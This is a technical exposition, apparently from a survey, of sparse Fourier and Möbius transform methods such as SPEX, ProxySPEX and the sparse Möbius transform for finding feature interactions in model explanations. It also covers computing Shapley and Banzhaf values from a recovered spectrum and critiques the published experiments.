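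A more lenient measure, the staircase rate, is the share of listed subsets that can be built from the empty set one feature at a time without leaving the list. It is 100 percent in this example, because the pair can be built by starting with "never". A stricter measure, the strong hierarchy rate, is the share of listed subsets whose subsets are all on the list. It is 75 percent here.

Butler and colleagues found direct subset rates above 80 percent and staircase rates close to 100 percent. The strong hierarchy rate fell somewhat as the list grew, but stayed high. They measured these rates on 20 inputs per task, using spectra that SPEX had recovered with an R² above 0.9. The evidence therefore covers only functions on which SPEX succeeds, and only subsets of up to five features, because SPEX's decoder cannot return larger ones.

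The direct subset rate can also be high without any hierarchy among the interactions, because each one-feature subset counts as 1 when the empty set is on the list. For example, a list could contain the empty set, 60 of a review's 300 words, and 39 pairs drawn at random from all the words. Each member of a pair is on the list with probability 0.2, so the expected rate is (61 + 39 × 0.2)/100, or about 69 percent. A rate over only subsets of two or more features would be more informative.

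Still, ordinary logical behavior should produce hierarchy. If an output rises only when five features are all present, all 32 subsets of those features have coefficients of equal size. A large coefficient on the five features together, with none on their smaller subsets, requires the output to follow a parity, meaning that it depends on whether an odd or even number of the five are present.

### From random masks to a list of coefficients

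ProxySPEX has five steps:

1. Draw masks uniformly at random and run the model on each one.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees that predict the output from the mask.
3. Calculate the exact spectrum of the trees.
4. Keep the largest coefficients and discard the rest.
5. Optionally, refit the remaining coefficients to the model's outputs by regression.

Gradient boosting predicts with a sum of many trees. Each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier trees, and a learning rate scales down its contribution. Butler and colleagues try 500, 1,000 and 5,000 trees, depth limits of three, five and none, and learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1. They choose among these settings by cross-validation, which tests each one on masks held out from training.

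The third step works from the leaves of a tree upward. A leaf is a constant, so its only coefficient is its value, on the empty set. Now suppose a node splits on feature i, with one branch for masks that remove i and another for masks that keep it. If the coefficients of S in the two branches are a (removed) and b (kept), then the node's coefficients are

F(S) = (a + b)/2 and F(S ∪ {i}) = (a − b)/2

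In the example with "never" and "fails", the scores were 0 with neither word, −1 with only one and +1 with both. A tree can represent these scores by splitting first on "never" and then on "fails".

| | Empty set | {fails} |
|---|---|---|
| Branch without "never" (scores 0 and −1) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Branch with "never" (scores −1 and +1) | 0 | −1 |

Half the sum of each column gives −0.25 for the empty set and −0.25 for {fails}. Half the difference gives −0.25 for {never} and (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 for the pair. These four coefficients are the same as before, and calculating them took no further queries. The transform is linear, so the spectrum of a boosted ensemble is the sum of the spectra of its trees.

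The resulting list of coefficients can be very long. A tree of depth d has up to 2^d leaves, each of which can contribute to 2^d subsets, so one tree can produce as many as 4^d coefficients. For film reviews and image captions, Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients predicted the model's outputs about as well as a much larger set. The refitting step can correct the sizes of these coefficients, but it cannot add a subset that the trees missed.

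### Why greedy trees miss isolated interactions

A tree chooses each split greedily, taking the largest immediate reduction in squared error. With plenty of masks, splitting first on feature i reduces the mean squared error by F({i})², because the averages of the two branches lie F({i}) above and below the overall average. Interactions that involve i don't affect the choice of first split.

Interaction coefficients start to matter at the next split. In the branch without i, the coefficient of {j} is F({j}) + F({i,j}), and in the branch with i it is F({j}) − F({i,j}). Splitting both branches on j therefore reduces the error by F({j})² + F({i,j})² on average. In the example, the first split on "never" reduces the error by only 0.0625, and the splits on "fails" reduce it by a further 0.625. The tree splits on "never" because of that word's small coefficient, which lets the next splits pick up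 the large coefficient of the pair.

Suppose f is the parity of five features out of 100. Until a path has split on four of the five, no split reduces the error, so the tree chooses splits based on random variation in the sample. If it chooses its first four features at random, all four belong to the subset about once in 784,000 paths. If f also had nonzero coefficients on smaller subsets of the five, each adding one feature to the last, the tree could find the full subset one feature at a time.

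Butler and colleagues tested both cases on artificial functions. Their "peak" function gives random coefficients to ten random subsets of five features each, and zero to every smaller subset. The hierarchical version also gives a random coefficient to every smaller subset contained in one of those ten. Boosted trees predicted the hierarchical function better than LASSO, random forests and neural networks. They were also the best choice for the film reviews, but they did poorly on the peak function.

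Random forests also consist of greedy trees, but each tree has to fit the whole function. A boosted tree can concentrate on what the earlier trees have not explained, so boosting is better at separating a sum of several hierarchies.

The peak function should be an easy case for SPEX. Ten coefficients rarely collide in 256 bins, and without a background of small coefficients every sign is correct, so SPEX can decode subsets of five features. ProxySPEX thus fails to recover some functions that SPEX can, but it needs fewer queries on the kind of function that language models seem to produce.

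### Queries and running time

The main experiments used 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words, 50 DROP passages of the same length, 50 HotpotQA examples with 64 to 128 sentences, and 50 captioned photographs from the MS-COCO dataset. For the photographs, the features are 48 image patches and the words of the caption, making 60 to 85 features in total. The model is CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match. Here f is CLIP's contrastive loss, which measures how well CLIP pairs the photograph with its caption among other images and captions.

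Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX predicts the outputs about 20 percent more faithfully than marginal methods and matches SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. They set its budget at 2 to 8 times n · log₂ n masks. The table compares these budgets with SPEX's largest standard design, which has 256 bins per group.

| Features | 2 · n · log₂ n | 8 · n · log₂ n | SPEX, 256 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
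| 72 | 888 | 3,554 | 27,648 |
| 384 | 6,593 | 26,373 | 35,328 |
| 1,000 | 19,932 | 79,726 | 43,008 |

The ProxySPEX budget grows slightly faster than n, while SPEX's grows only with log n for a fixed number of bins. With 1,000 features, the upper end of the ProxySPEX range is nearly twice the budget of the SPEX design. Experimenters choose the budget, and trees may need fewer masks, but a tenfold saving on inputs of up to 512 features does not guarantee the same saving on longer ones.

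The saving in time is also smaller than the saving in queries. ProxySPEX was about three times faster on film reviews with DistilBERT and about five times faster on the photographs with CLIP. These models run quickly, so fitting the trees takes a noticeable share of the time. Testing 18 combinations of settings with five-fold cross-validation requires 90 fits, some with 5,000 trees. For a model that takes 1.7 seconds per query, the queries would take up most of the time, and the speedup should be closer to tenfold.

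### Interactions between training images

Another advantage of random masks is that somebody may already have run them. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to study how individual training images affect a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each of the 50,000 training images is a feature, and a mask specifies which of them the classifier learns from. For a given test image, f is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one.

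Each query requires training a new classifier, but another research team had already trained 300,000, each on half of the images. The same masks work for every test image because each classifier can score them all. These 300,000 queries are only 0.38 times n · log₂ n, far below the usual budget. By the formula for its BCH design, SPEX would need 62,208 queries for 50,000 features, but those queries would have to use the masks that SPEX specifies, so none of the existing classifiers would help.

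Butler and colleagues examined 60 test images, six from each class, for two kinds of interaction between training images. Training images are redundant if their combined effect is smaller than expected from their separate effects, as is often the case with near-duplicates, and synergistic if it is larger. One example in their later overview is a car whose classification depends on a low sports car, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle with a horizontal stripe. In another, a group of redundant dog pictures with similar silhouettes affects the classification of a horse.

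Most of the evidence is pictures like these. The redundant images look alike, which would be unlikely if the algorithm had found only noise. The synergies are less convincing, because it is easy to find a shared trait among a few vehicles, and the algorithm had about 1.25 billion pairs of images to choose from. Butler and colleagues also acknowledge that their rule for identifying synergy is a heuristic. For one frog, it selected bird pictures that were actually redundant. A stronger test would remove a supposedly synergistic pair, retrain the classifier several times, and compare the result with the effects of removing each image alone.

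### Pruning attention heads

In the second application, Butler and colleagues did test the explanation by intervening. They looked for attention heads that they could remove from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while keeping its accuracy high on multiple-choice questions about American history. The features are the 96 heads of three neighboring layers, and f is the accuracy on 120 questions. They ran 5,000 random masks, about 8 times n · log₂ n, for each of three such groups of layers, at the beginning, middle and end of the model.

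They then searched the surrogate for the best set of heads of a given size. This is an optimization problem with yes-or-no variables, and an integer programming solver can handle it because the surrogate has few terms. Finally, they removed the other heads and measured the model's accuracy on the remaining 111 questions.

They compared the heads ProxySPEX chose with those chosen by LASSO, which scores each head separately, and with the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. ProxySPEX's set had the highest test accuracy in every layer group and at every size they tried. Butler and colleagues add in their overview that pruning can make the model more accurate than it was with all its heads.

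The result is encouragingly consistent, but 111 questions is a small sample. At an accuracy of about 60 percent, the standard error is nearly five percentage points, so a small gain over the full model could easily be chance. The comparison also doesn't show whether boosted trees were necessary. With 96 heads, there are only 4,657 subsets of at most two heads, so LASSO with a term for each pair would have been easy to run on the same 5,000 masks.

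In the spectra, single heads account for most of the variance in the first layers. Interactions matter more in later layers, especially those between heads in the same layer. However, the way heads are removed creates some of these within-layer interactions. Butler and colleagues set the removed heads to zero and multiply the output of the layer's other heads by 32 divided by the number kept. Each head's contribution therefore depends on how many others in its layer remain, even if the heads otherwise act independently. The rescaling is the same in every layer, so it does not by itself explain why interactions increase with depth, but it makes the within-layer share hard to interpret.

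### What remains of the sparse transform

ProxySPEX searches for large coefficients by fitting boosted trees instead of using bins, shifts and peeling, but this search isn't guaranteed to find them. It still uses the Fourier representation, which combines thousands of trees into one list of coefficients where each subset appears once. Because small trees have concentrated spectra, a short part of that list can be enough to approximate the fitted trees.

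The Fourier step may be unnecessary if the user wants a different kind of interaction score. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees to masked outputs but calculates the scores directly from the leaves, avoiding the 4^d coefficients. In tests on nine datasets, it was usually between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than extracting and converting the Fourier coefficients. The exception was third-order scores from depth-three trees, where Fourier extraction could be slightly faster on large datasets.

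Thies and colleagues also found that truncation limits ProxySPEX's accuracy. The version in the shapiq library keeps the fewest coefficients that make up 95 percent of the trees' total squared weight. When they raised this cutoff, the scores moved toward those of ProxySHAP. On one dataset with 85 features, even a cutoff of 99.9 percent discarded more than 48 percent of the coefficients, and the scores barely improved. Many tiny coefficients can matter because each score may sum the coefficients of many subsets.

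ProxySHAP can also correct for the difference between the trees and the model by estimating interaction scores from the trees' errors. The correction helps most with fewer than 30 features. For interactions of three or more features in larger problems, it often adds more noise than it removes.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. The comparison is not entirely fair to ProxySPEX, because Thies and colleagues gave both methods the same default trees, while ProxySPEX's designers choose the settings by cross-validation. In all the tabular datasets with more than 25 features, the model to be explained also used boosted trees, which suits any method that fits trees. But ProxySHAP also did better on neural networks. On CLIP, it needed substantially fewer queries than ProxySPEX to reach the same R².

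ProxySHAP is therefore the better choice for a user who wants accurate interaction scores. ProxySPEX truncates in order to give a short list of subsets that predicts the outputs, which loses some accuracy. The two aims can also be combined. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses ProxySPEX only to choose which Fourier terms to include, then estimates their coefficients in a separate regression, similar to ProxySPEX's own optional refitting step.

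### A pretrained network in place of the trees

Other learners could replace trees in the search for interactions. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables of data that can make predictions on a new table without further training. The paper's method, TabDistill, fits TabPFN to a dataset and runs SPEX on its prediction for each row. It then adds the interactions SPEX finds most often to a generalized additive model, an interpretable model that sums a separate curve for each feature and a few interaction terms.

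TabDistill uses SPEX as a component. Jia and colleagues compared seven versions of TabDistill with two other methods on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets. The other methods were FAST, a standard greedy method that considers only pairs, and RuleFit, which takes interactions from the rules of a random forest. By mean absolute error on the regression tasks, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5, compared with 4.6 for FAST and 5.2 for RuleFit.

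These results are weak evidence of how well SPEX searches. All the datasets have fewer than ten features, so each row has at most 512 masks, and Jia and colleagues gave SPEX 500 queries. With almost the same number of queries, an ordinary Walsh-Hadamard transform would give every coefficient exactly. The version of TabDistill that ranked interactions by their raw Fourier coefficients also did no better than FAST overall, with an average rank of 4.6. It was among the best when choosing one interaction and the worst when choosing eight. The main version ranks interactions by Faith-Banzhaf scores calculated from the same SPEX surrogate.

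A separate experiment is more relevant to the weakness of boosted trees. Jia and colleagues generated functions with one to three non-zero Fourier coefficients, on the empty set and on random subsets of at most three features, and trained several learners on noisy examples. In the hardest setting, with 15 features (32,768 possible coefficients) and 400 training examples, TabPFN predicted new examples well and had its clearest advantage over the other learners. Because these functions have so few non-zero coefficients, a subset of three features usually appears without its smaller subsets, a case that greedy trees handle badly.

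But the competitors were weak for this task. Ridge regression on the raw features cannot represent interactions, random forests are greedy, and the additive model normally includes only pairwise interactions. The experiment did not include SPEX or LASSO on parity functions. The 15 features have only 576 subsets of size three or less. By the rough constant of 1.9 used earlier, LASSO would need about 36 noiseless examples to find three coefficients among them.

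A pretrained network might therefore find interactions that boosted trees miss, but tests on 15 features cannot show whether it would on a review of several hundred words. It would also need a second step to extract the coefficients, because a simple recursion can read them from a tree but not from a neural network. TabDistill uses SPEX for this step, which Jia and colleagues note takes a lot of computation on large datasets. They suggest putting a simpler model in between, as ProxySPEX does.

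## Recovering AND interactions instead of parities

A Fourier coefficient describes how the output follows the parity of a subset. For "never fails", most people would find it more natural to say that each word alone lowers the score and the two together raise it. The Möbius expansion quantifies this description. Like the Fourier expansion, it has one term for each subset of features, but a term is active only when the mask keeps every feature in its subset.

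### Terms that need all their features

Let a(S) be the AND coefficient of subset S. The output for a mask is the sum of the coefficients of all subsets that the mask keeps whole:

f(m) = Σ a(S), over all S whose features m keeps

Solving these equations for the coefficients gives

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · f(T), over all T ⊆ S

where f(T) is the output when the mask keeps only the features in T. Game theorists call these coefficients Harsanyi dividends, and Shapley values divide each one equally among its features.

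In the "never fails" example, the score was 0 with neither word, −1 with either word alone and +1 with both. The empty set therefore has coefficient 0, each single word has −1, and the pair has 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +3. These coefficients add up to the score for both words, 0 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 1. Removing "never" deletes the two terms that contain it and leaves −1.

The same coefficients follow from the Fourier spectrum. The parity sign of feature i equals 1 − 2m_i, where m_i is the feature's bit in the mask. Multiplying out these factors for every parity function and collecting terms gives the rule that Kang and colleagues list in the SPEX paper:

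a(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), over all T that contain S

For {never}, this is −2 × (−0.25 + 0.75) = −1, and for the pair it is 4 × 0.75 = 3.

AND terms are easy to read, but they describe unusual inputs. The AND coefficient of a pair depends on only four masks, all of which remove everything outside the pair. In a 300-word review, these masks leave at most two words. The pair's Fourier coefficient instead averages over all the ways of keeping or removing the other 298 words. This difference doesn't appear in the two-word example because the rest of the sentence stays fixed.

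### Sparsity depends on the basis

Suppose f is 1 if ten particular features are all present and 0 otherwise. This function is a single AND term, but its Fourier transform has 2^10 = 1,024 nonzero coefficients, each equal to ±1/1,024. The same is true of a decision-tree leaf at depth ten.

Now suppose f is 1 if the mask keeps an odd number of the ten features and 0 otherwise. This function has only two nonzero Fourier coefficients, 1/2 for the empty set and −1/2 for the set of all ten features. In the AND expansion, every non-empty subset S of the ten has the coefficient (−2)^(|S|−1). These 1,023 coefficients reach 512 in absolute value, although f is always 0 or 1. For d features, an AND has 2^d nonzero Fourier coefficients, and a parity has 2^d − 1 nonzero AND coefficients of up to 2^(d−1) in absolute value. Both expansions have the same degree, so low degree is not a reason to prefer either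 one.

Redundant features produce many nonzero coefficients in both the Fourier and AND bases. When any one of ten sentences is enough to answer a question, there are 1,023 small Fourier coefficients and 1,023 AND coefficients of ±1. Wendler and colleagues study a third basis, in which a term is active when the mask removes all of its features. In that basis, the same example has only two nonzero coefficients, 1 for the empty set and −1 for the set of all ten sentences.

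In one of their tests, the choice of basis mattered for exact recovery but less for approximation. The test function scores sets of sensors in a water network. With 20 sensors, their algorithm represented it exactly with 102 coefficients and 734 queries, while even the 524,288 largest Fourier coefficients left a tiny error. However, the 512 largest Fourier coefficients gave a relative error of only 0.00014.

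An AND of many features also has little effect on faithfulness, because random masks rarely activate it. An AND of 20 features is active on about one mask in a million, so a surrogate can omit it and keep nearly the same R². But the full input does activate it, so the term contributes its full coefficient there. AND terms are therefore better suited to explaining the output on the full input, while parities are better suited to describing average behavior under random masking.

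### The sparse Möbius transform

*Learning to Understand* adapts hashing and peeling to AND terms with an algorithm called the sparse Möbius transform (SMT). Five of SPEX's seven authors wrote the paper a year before SPEX.

The experimenter chooses b groups of features and runs one mask for each of the 2^b ways of switching the groups on and off. A mask removes every feature in a switched-off group and keeps the rest. A small Möbius transform of the outputs then gives 2^b bins. Each bin is the sum of the coefficients of all subsets that touch the same combination of groups. A subset touches a group if they share at least one feature. With {never} as the only group, the output is 1 for the full sentence and −1 without "never". The bin of subsets that miss the group is −1, and the bin of subsets that touch it is 1 − (−1) = 2, the sum of the coefficients −1 and +3.

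Parity hashing checks whether a subset shares an odd number of features with a group, while SMT checks whether it shares any. Group testing uses the second kind of check. Robert Dorfman introduced it to screen soldiers for syphilis. A laboratory pools blood from many soldiers and tests the mixture, which is positive if at least one of them is infected. Well-chosen pools can identify the infected soldiers with far fewer tests than testing each soldier separately.

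SMT identifies the subset in a bin in the same way. It repeats the masks with an extra set of features removed, which deletes every term that includes any of those features. A singleton's value either stays the same or drops to zero, which gives the result of one pooled test. Any other value indicates a collision. Three tests are enough to identify a single word among the six in "Her acting never fails to impress". The first removes words 1 to 4, the second removes words 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the third removes words 1, 3 and 5. The bin for "never", the third word, drops to zero in only the first and third tests, and no other word gives this pattern.

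The paper proves two bounds on the number of queries needed for exactly sparse functions. If the s non-zero coefficients belong to uniformly random subsets, and s is at most about 2^(n/3), the number of queries grows as s · n. If they belong to random subsets of at most d features, the number grows as s · d · log n, as long as d grows no faster than about n^0.4. These rates are the same as for parities, and all the queries are non-adaptive.

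The second assumption is less realistic than it sounds. If subsets of at most five features are drawn uniformly at random from 100 features, 95 percent have exactly five, so the groups have to be sized for five-feature subsets. For such a subset to share a feature with a group half the time, each feature should join the group with probability 0.13. With eight groups, a single feature then misses all of them with probability 0.33, so about a third of the single-feature terms would land in the same bin. The paper acknowledges that real interactions may also be correlated, since words that interact in pairs are likely to appear together in important triples.

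In simulations with 1,000 features and 100 random non-zero coefficients, SMT recovered all the coefficients with about 100,000 queries. With ten interactions of five features each, it could still run on more than 100 features, where methods that list every subset became too slow.

The paper also tests SMT on a breast cancer classifier, a sentiment model with reviews of 17 to 38 words, and a multiple-choice model with passages of 15 sentences. On the first two, SMT's surrogates were up to twice as faithful as Shapley or Banzhaf values with the same number of terms. On the third, its advantage over the best additive surrogate was small, probably because one sentence usually contains the answer. The comparison somewhat favors SMT, because its coefficients were refitted by regression on random masks and the Shapley and Banzhaf values were not. The results are therefore better evidence of whether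 SMT chose useful subsets than of whether it measured their coefficients accurately.

### Choosing masks after seeing earlier outputs

*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang et al., 2026) drops the assumption that the subsets are random. Its algorithms use earlier outputs to choose each mask, so they can split any bin that still contains nonzero coefficients and abandon the empty ones. The search resembles the Goldreich-Levin tree but uses exact sums of coefficients instead of estimated sums of squares.

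The fully adaptive algorithm, FASMT, follows one branch at a time. In the "never fails" example it works like this:

1. The full sentence scores 1, which is the sum of all the coefficients.
2. Without "never", the score is −1, so the terms that contain "never" add up to 2.
3. With both words removed, the score is 0. The empty set therefore has the coefficient 0, which leaves −1 for {fails}.
4. With only "never" kept, the score is −1. Subtracting the empty set's 0 gives −1 for {never}, which leaves 2 + 1 = 3 for the pair.

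This small example uses all four masks, but in a larger problem, a bin that sums to zero rules out a whole branch. FASMT chooses its groups by binary splitting, which repeatedly halves a block of features until it finds a member of the subset.

FASMT chooses each mask based on the previous output, so its queries cannot run in parallel. The partially adaptive version, PASMT, uses a fixed list of groups and splits every surviving bin with the same group in each round. It needs more queries but far fewer rounds. A hybrid runs a shorter version of PASMT first and finishes with FASMT. The table compares them for 100 features and 100 non-zero coefficients on subsets of at most five features. Except for Wendler and colleagues' algorithm, the figures ignore constant factors and use logarithms to base 2.

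| Algorithm | Queries grow as | Rounds grow as | Queries in the example | Rounds in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT (random subsets only) | s · d · log n | 1 | 3,300 | 1 |
| Wendler and colleagues | s · n | n | 9,400 | 100 |
| FASMT | s · d · log(n/d) | s · d · log(n/d) | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| PASMT | s · d² · log n | d² · log n | 16,600 | 170 |
| Hybrid | s · d · log n | d · log n + s · d | 3,300 | 530 |

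At 1.7 seconds per query, FASMT would take about an hour no matter how many processors were available. PASMT would take about five minutes on a hundred processors and nearly eight hours on one.

Erginbas and colleagues also prove that any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of s · d · log(n/d)/log s queries. They compare the information needed to identify the terms with the information each query can provide. Each term has at least (n/d)^d possible subsets, and if the coefficients are whole numbers from 1 to s, an output has at most s² + 1 possible values. FASMT's query count is therefore within a factor of about log s of the best possible.

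Choosing masks deliberately, rather than at random, matters more for AND terms than for parities. Distinguishing an AND of features 1 to 4 from an AND of features 1 to 5 requires a mask that keeps the first four and removes the fifth. A uniformly random mask does this with probability 1/32. For subsets of 19 and 20 features, the probability is about one in a million. Keeping more features makes such masks more common, but it also makes the two terms almost indistinguishable on the other masks. Regression on random masks is therefore practical only for small ANDs.

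The adaptive algorithms assume that the non-zero coefficients in a bin never sum to zero. If "never fails" scored 0 instead of +1, the coefficients would be −1, −1 and +2. The first query would return 0, and FASMT would stop and report no interactions. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a neural network, whose outputs vary continuously. Wendler and colleagues' algorithm has the same weakness. They reduce it by combining several outputs with random weights, which can require up to about n times as many queries.

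Erginbas and colleagues tested FASMT on simulated queries to known circuits and metabolic networks. The circuits had 243 to 3,719 components, with up to 17 joined by one wire. The metabolic networks had 485 to 1,877 compounds, with up to 331 in one reaction. A query returns the number of wires or reactions whose components or compounds are all kept, so each wire or reaction is a single AND term. For the largest reaction, that term would have more than 2^300 Fourier coefficients. But every AND coefficient in these tests is +1, so terms cannot cancel, and the outputs are exact. None of the tests involves a machine-learning model.

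### How the AND basis amplifies noise

Kang and colleagues write that SMT fails in practice because its basis is not orthogonal and therefore amplifies noise. Their criticism deserves some weight because they include everyone who designed SMT.

The formula for a(S) adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs without averaging them. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in a(S) has standard deviation 2^(|S|/2) · σ, which is 2σ for a pair, 5.7σ for five features and 32σ for ten. In a Fourier coefficient estimated from 10,000 random masks, the output errors contribute a standard deviation of 0.01σ, whatever the size of the subset.

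Hashing has the same problem. With eight groups, a bin of subsets that touch four of them combines 16 outputs and has an error of 4σ, while the bin of subsets that touch all eight has an error of 16σ. A Fourier bin averages its 256 outputs, so its error is σ/16. *Learning to Understand* proves a bound for a noise-tolerant version of SMT, but the proof adds errors of equal size to the bins after the small transform, so it doesn't account for how that transform amplifies errors.

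The objection applies to deterministic models too, because the functions they compute in practice are only approximately sparse. Suppose the output of a 20-feature model changes by 0.1, but only on the mask that removes every feature. All 1,048,576 AND coefficients then change by 0.1, because the empty set is a subset of every S. Each Fourier coefficient changes by only about 0.0000001. A small irregularity in the model can therefore destroy sparsity in the AND basis while barely changing the large Fourier coefficients.

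The 2026 paper does not answer this objection. FASMT and PASMT assume exact outputs, and both discard a bin only if its sum is zero, which would almost never happen with noise or a background of small terms. They also find coefficients by repeated subtraction, so errors in early coefficients carry over into later ones. Erginbas and colleagues list robustness to noise as an open question and suggest using noise-tolerant group testing, particularly in PASMT. Such tests tolerate some wrong yes-or-no answers, but here the answers come from differences between outputs, so the errors in those differences would have to be controlled first.

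### Computing AND terms from a Fourier spectrum

To get around this problem, Kang and colleagues propose searching for parities and then converting them to AND interactions. The conversion takes no further queries, and the resulting AND coefficients describe the surrogate exactly. The table shows this conversion applied to the coefficients on the SPEX poster for "Her acting never fails to impress", treating them as the complete surrogate. The poster uses +1 for a kept word, so the signs in the conversion rule change accordingly.

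| Subset | Fourier coefficient on the poster | AND coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | 0 | −0.10 |
| never | −0.45 | 0.70 |
| fails | −0.61 | −0.68 |
| to | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| impress | 0.37 | 3.74 |
| never, fails | 0.70 | −1.08 |
| never, impress | −0.53 | −6.00 |
| fails, impress | 0 | −3.88 |
| never, fails, impress | 0.97 | 7.76 |

Both columns give 0.44 for the full sentence, but the terms in the AND column are large and mostly cancel. The coefficient for the pair "never fails" also changes sign. Its Fourier coefficient averages over texts with and without "impress", while its AND coefficient describes only texts without it. *Learning to Understand* calculated AND coefficients directly from a BERT sentiment classifier's outputs on the same sentence and found a strongly positive one for this pair. The two examples may use different models, so the disagreement does not prove that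 the conversion went wrong, but it does make the sign of a converted coefficient hard to trust without checking.

The conversion avoids amplifying noise during the search, but it still multiplies errors in the recovered spectrum. The factor is 8 for three features, so an error of 0.02 in the coefficient of the three words becomes 0.16 in their AND coefficient. For five features, the factor is 32. Each coefficient the search missed also adds an error to the AND coefficients of all subsets of its features.

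Single features and pairs have factors of only 2 and 4, so their AND coefficients can be reasonably accurate if the search has found nearly all the larger subsets that contain them. Large ANDs cannot be recovered. For example, an AND of ten features that adds 1 to the output on the full input has Fourier coefficients of only about 0.001, which SPEX would normally miss. The term would then be missing from SPEX's surrogate, so converting the surrogate to ANDs could not recover it.

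## Computing Shapley values from a recovered spectrum

Once an algorithm has recovered the large Fourier coefficients, most standard explanation scores can be computed from them without further queries. The best known is the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in f when feature i is restored, if all features start out removed and are restored one at a time in random order. Computing this average directly requires the value of f on all 2^n masks, whereas computing it from a spectrum with s coefficients requires a sum of at most s terms.

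### Deriving the formulas

Because f is a weighted sum of parity functions, it is enough to find the Shapley value of feature i for a single parity function χ_S. If S does not contain i, restoring i never changes χ_S. If S does contain i, let r be the number of other members of S already restored. Restoring i then takes χ_S from (−1)^r to −(−1)^r, a change of −2 · (−1)^r.

In a random order, feature i is equally likely to hold any place among the members of S, so r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to |S| − 1. The signs (−1)^r alternate between +1 and −1. If |S| is even, they cancel. If it is odd, one +1 is left over and the average is 1/|S|. Therefore

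Shapley value of i = −2 · Σ F(S)/|S|, over all odd-sized S that contain i

In the "never fails" example, the only odd-sized subset that contains "never" is {never}, so the Shapley value of "never" is −2 × (−0.25) = +0.5. "Fails" has the same value, and the two add up to 1, the difference between the score with both words and the score with neither. The pair has the largest coefficient but contributes nothing to either value, because the parity of two features is the same whether both are present or both are absent.

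The Banzhaf rule, −2F({i}), follows in the same way. When the other features are kept or removed at random, r is equally likely to be even or odd unless i is the only member of S, so the contributions from larger sets containing i average to zero.

Kang and colleagues derive most of the conversions in the following table, and Butler and colleagues add the one for OR scores. T is the subset being scored, t is the number of features in T, and u is the number in S.

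| Score | Formula | "Never fails" |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value of i | −2F({i}) | +0.5 for each word |
| Shapley value of i | −2 · Σ F(S)/u, over S containing i with u odd | +0.5 for each word |
| Banzhaf interaction of T | (−2)^t · F(T) | +3 for the pair |
| Shapley interaction of T | (−2)^t · Σ F(S)/(u − t + 1), over S containing T with u − t even | +3 for the pair |
| Faith-Banzhaf score of T, up to size ℓ | (−2)^t · Σ F(S), over S containing T with u ≤ ℓ | −1 for each word, +3 for the pair (ℓ = 2) |
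| OR score of a non-empty T | −(−2)^t · Σ (−1)^u · F(S), over S containing T | +2 for each word, −3 for the pair |

An OR term is active when the mask keeps at least one of its features. When the mask keeps both words, all three terms are active and the score is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. OR scores suit redundant features. For example, if any one of ten sentences is enough to answer a question, a single OR term describes f exactly.

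Dividing each AND coefficient equally among its features gives the same Shapley values. For "never", the value is −1 + 3/2 = 0.5. The ProxySPEX code in shapiq uses a converter that starts from AND coefficients. For large subsets, the Fourier formula takes less computation, because one Fourier coefficient on 20 features expands into about a million AND coefficients.

### When the scores mislead

Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal when only single words and pairs matter, but they can differ when larger subsets do. The table shows both values, computed from the coefficients on the SPEX poster for "Her acting never fails to impress", with the signs adjusted for the poster's convention. The last column shows how far the surrogate's score falls when one word is removed from the full sentence.

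| Word | Banzhaf value | Shapley value | Fall in score without the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | −0.90 | −0.25 | 1.38 |
| fails | −1.22 | −0.57 | 2.12 |
| to | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| impress | 0.74 | 1.39 | 1.62 |

Both scores are negative for "never" and "fails", yet deleting either word from the actual sentence makes the model's output much lower. The calculations are correct, but each score averages over many masks, most of which leave the phrase incomplete. A score of −0.25 for "never" therefore does not mean that the word makes this sentence less positive. The coefficient of 0.97 on "never", "fails" and "impress" explains the discrepancy, so it is worth keeping the spectrum after calculating the scores.

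### How errors in the spectrum affect the scores

Small irregularities in f barely change the Fourier coefficients, but not every score computed from them is as robust. A feature's Banzhaf value depends on only one coefficient and doubles its error. A Banzhaf interaction of t features multiplies the error in its coefficient by 2^t, as the AND conversion does. A feature's Shapley value adds up the errors from every odd-sized subset that contains the feature, including those the search missed.

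Suppose a surrogate for 20 features is right on every mask except the full input, where it is too low by 1. Its coefficients and Banzhaf values are then off by only one or two millionths, and its R² is almost 1. But the Shapley values always add up to f on the full input minus f with everything removed, so their sum is too low by 1, and each feature's value is too low by 0.05.

Surrogates trained on random masks are vulnerable to this kind of error. With 100 features, a random mask almost always keeps between 35 and 65 of them. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each possible number of other features present, from 0 to 99, so about 70 percent of its weight falls outside that range, where the surrogate has to extrapolate. Querying the model twice more, once on the full input and once with every feature removed, provides a partial check. If the difference between the two outputs is far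 from the sum of the computed Shapley values, the surrogate is unreliable for this purpose.

### One spectrum for every input

SPEX and ProxySPEX recover the spectrum of one input's response to masking, so each new input needs new queries. If the model's inputs are strings of n bits, such as the answers on a yes-or-no questionnaire, an experimenter can instead recover the spectrum of the model h(x) over all possible inputs x, and then explain any number of them without running the model again. *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024) develops this idea into a method called FourierShap.

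A bit must be either 0 or 1, so it cannot be missing. SHAP therefore replaces each removed feature with its value in a background point, usually a row of the training data, and averages the results over many such points.

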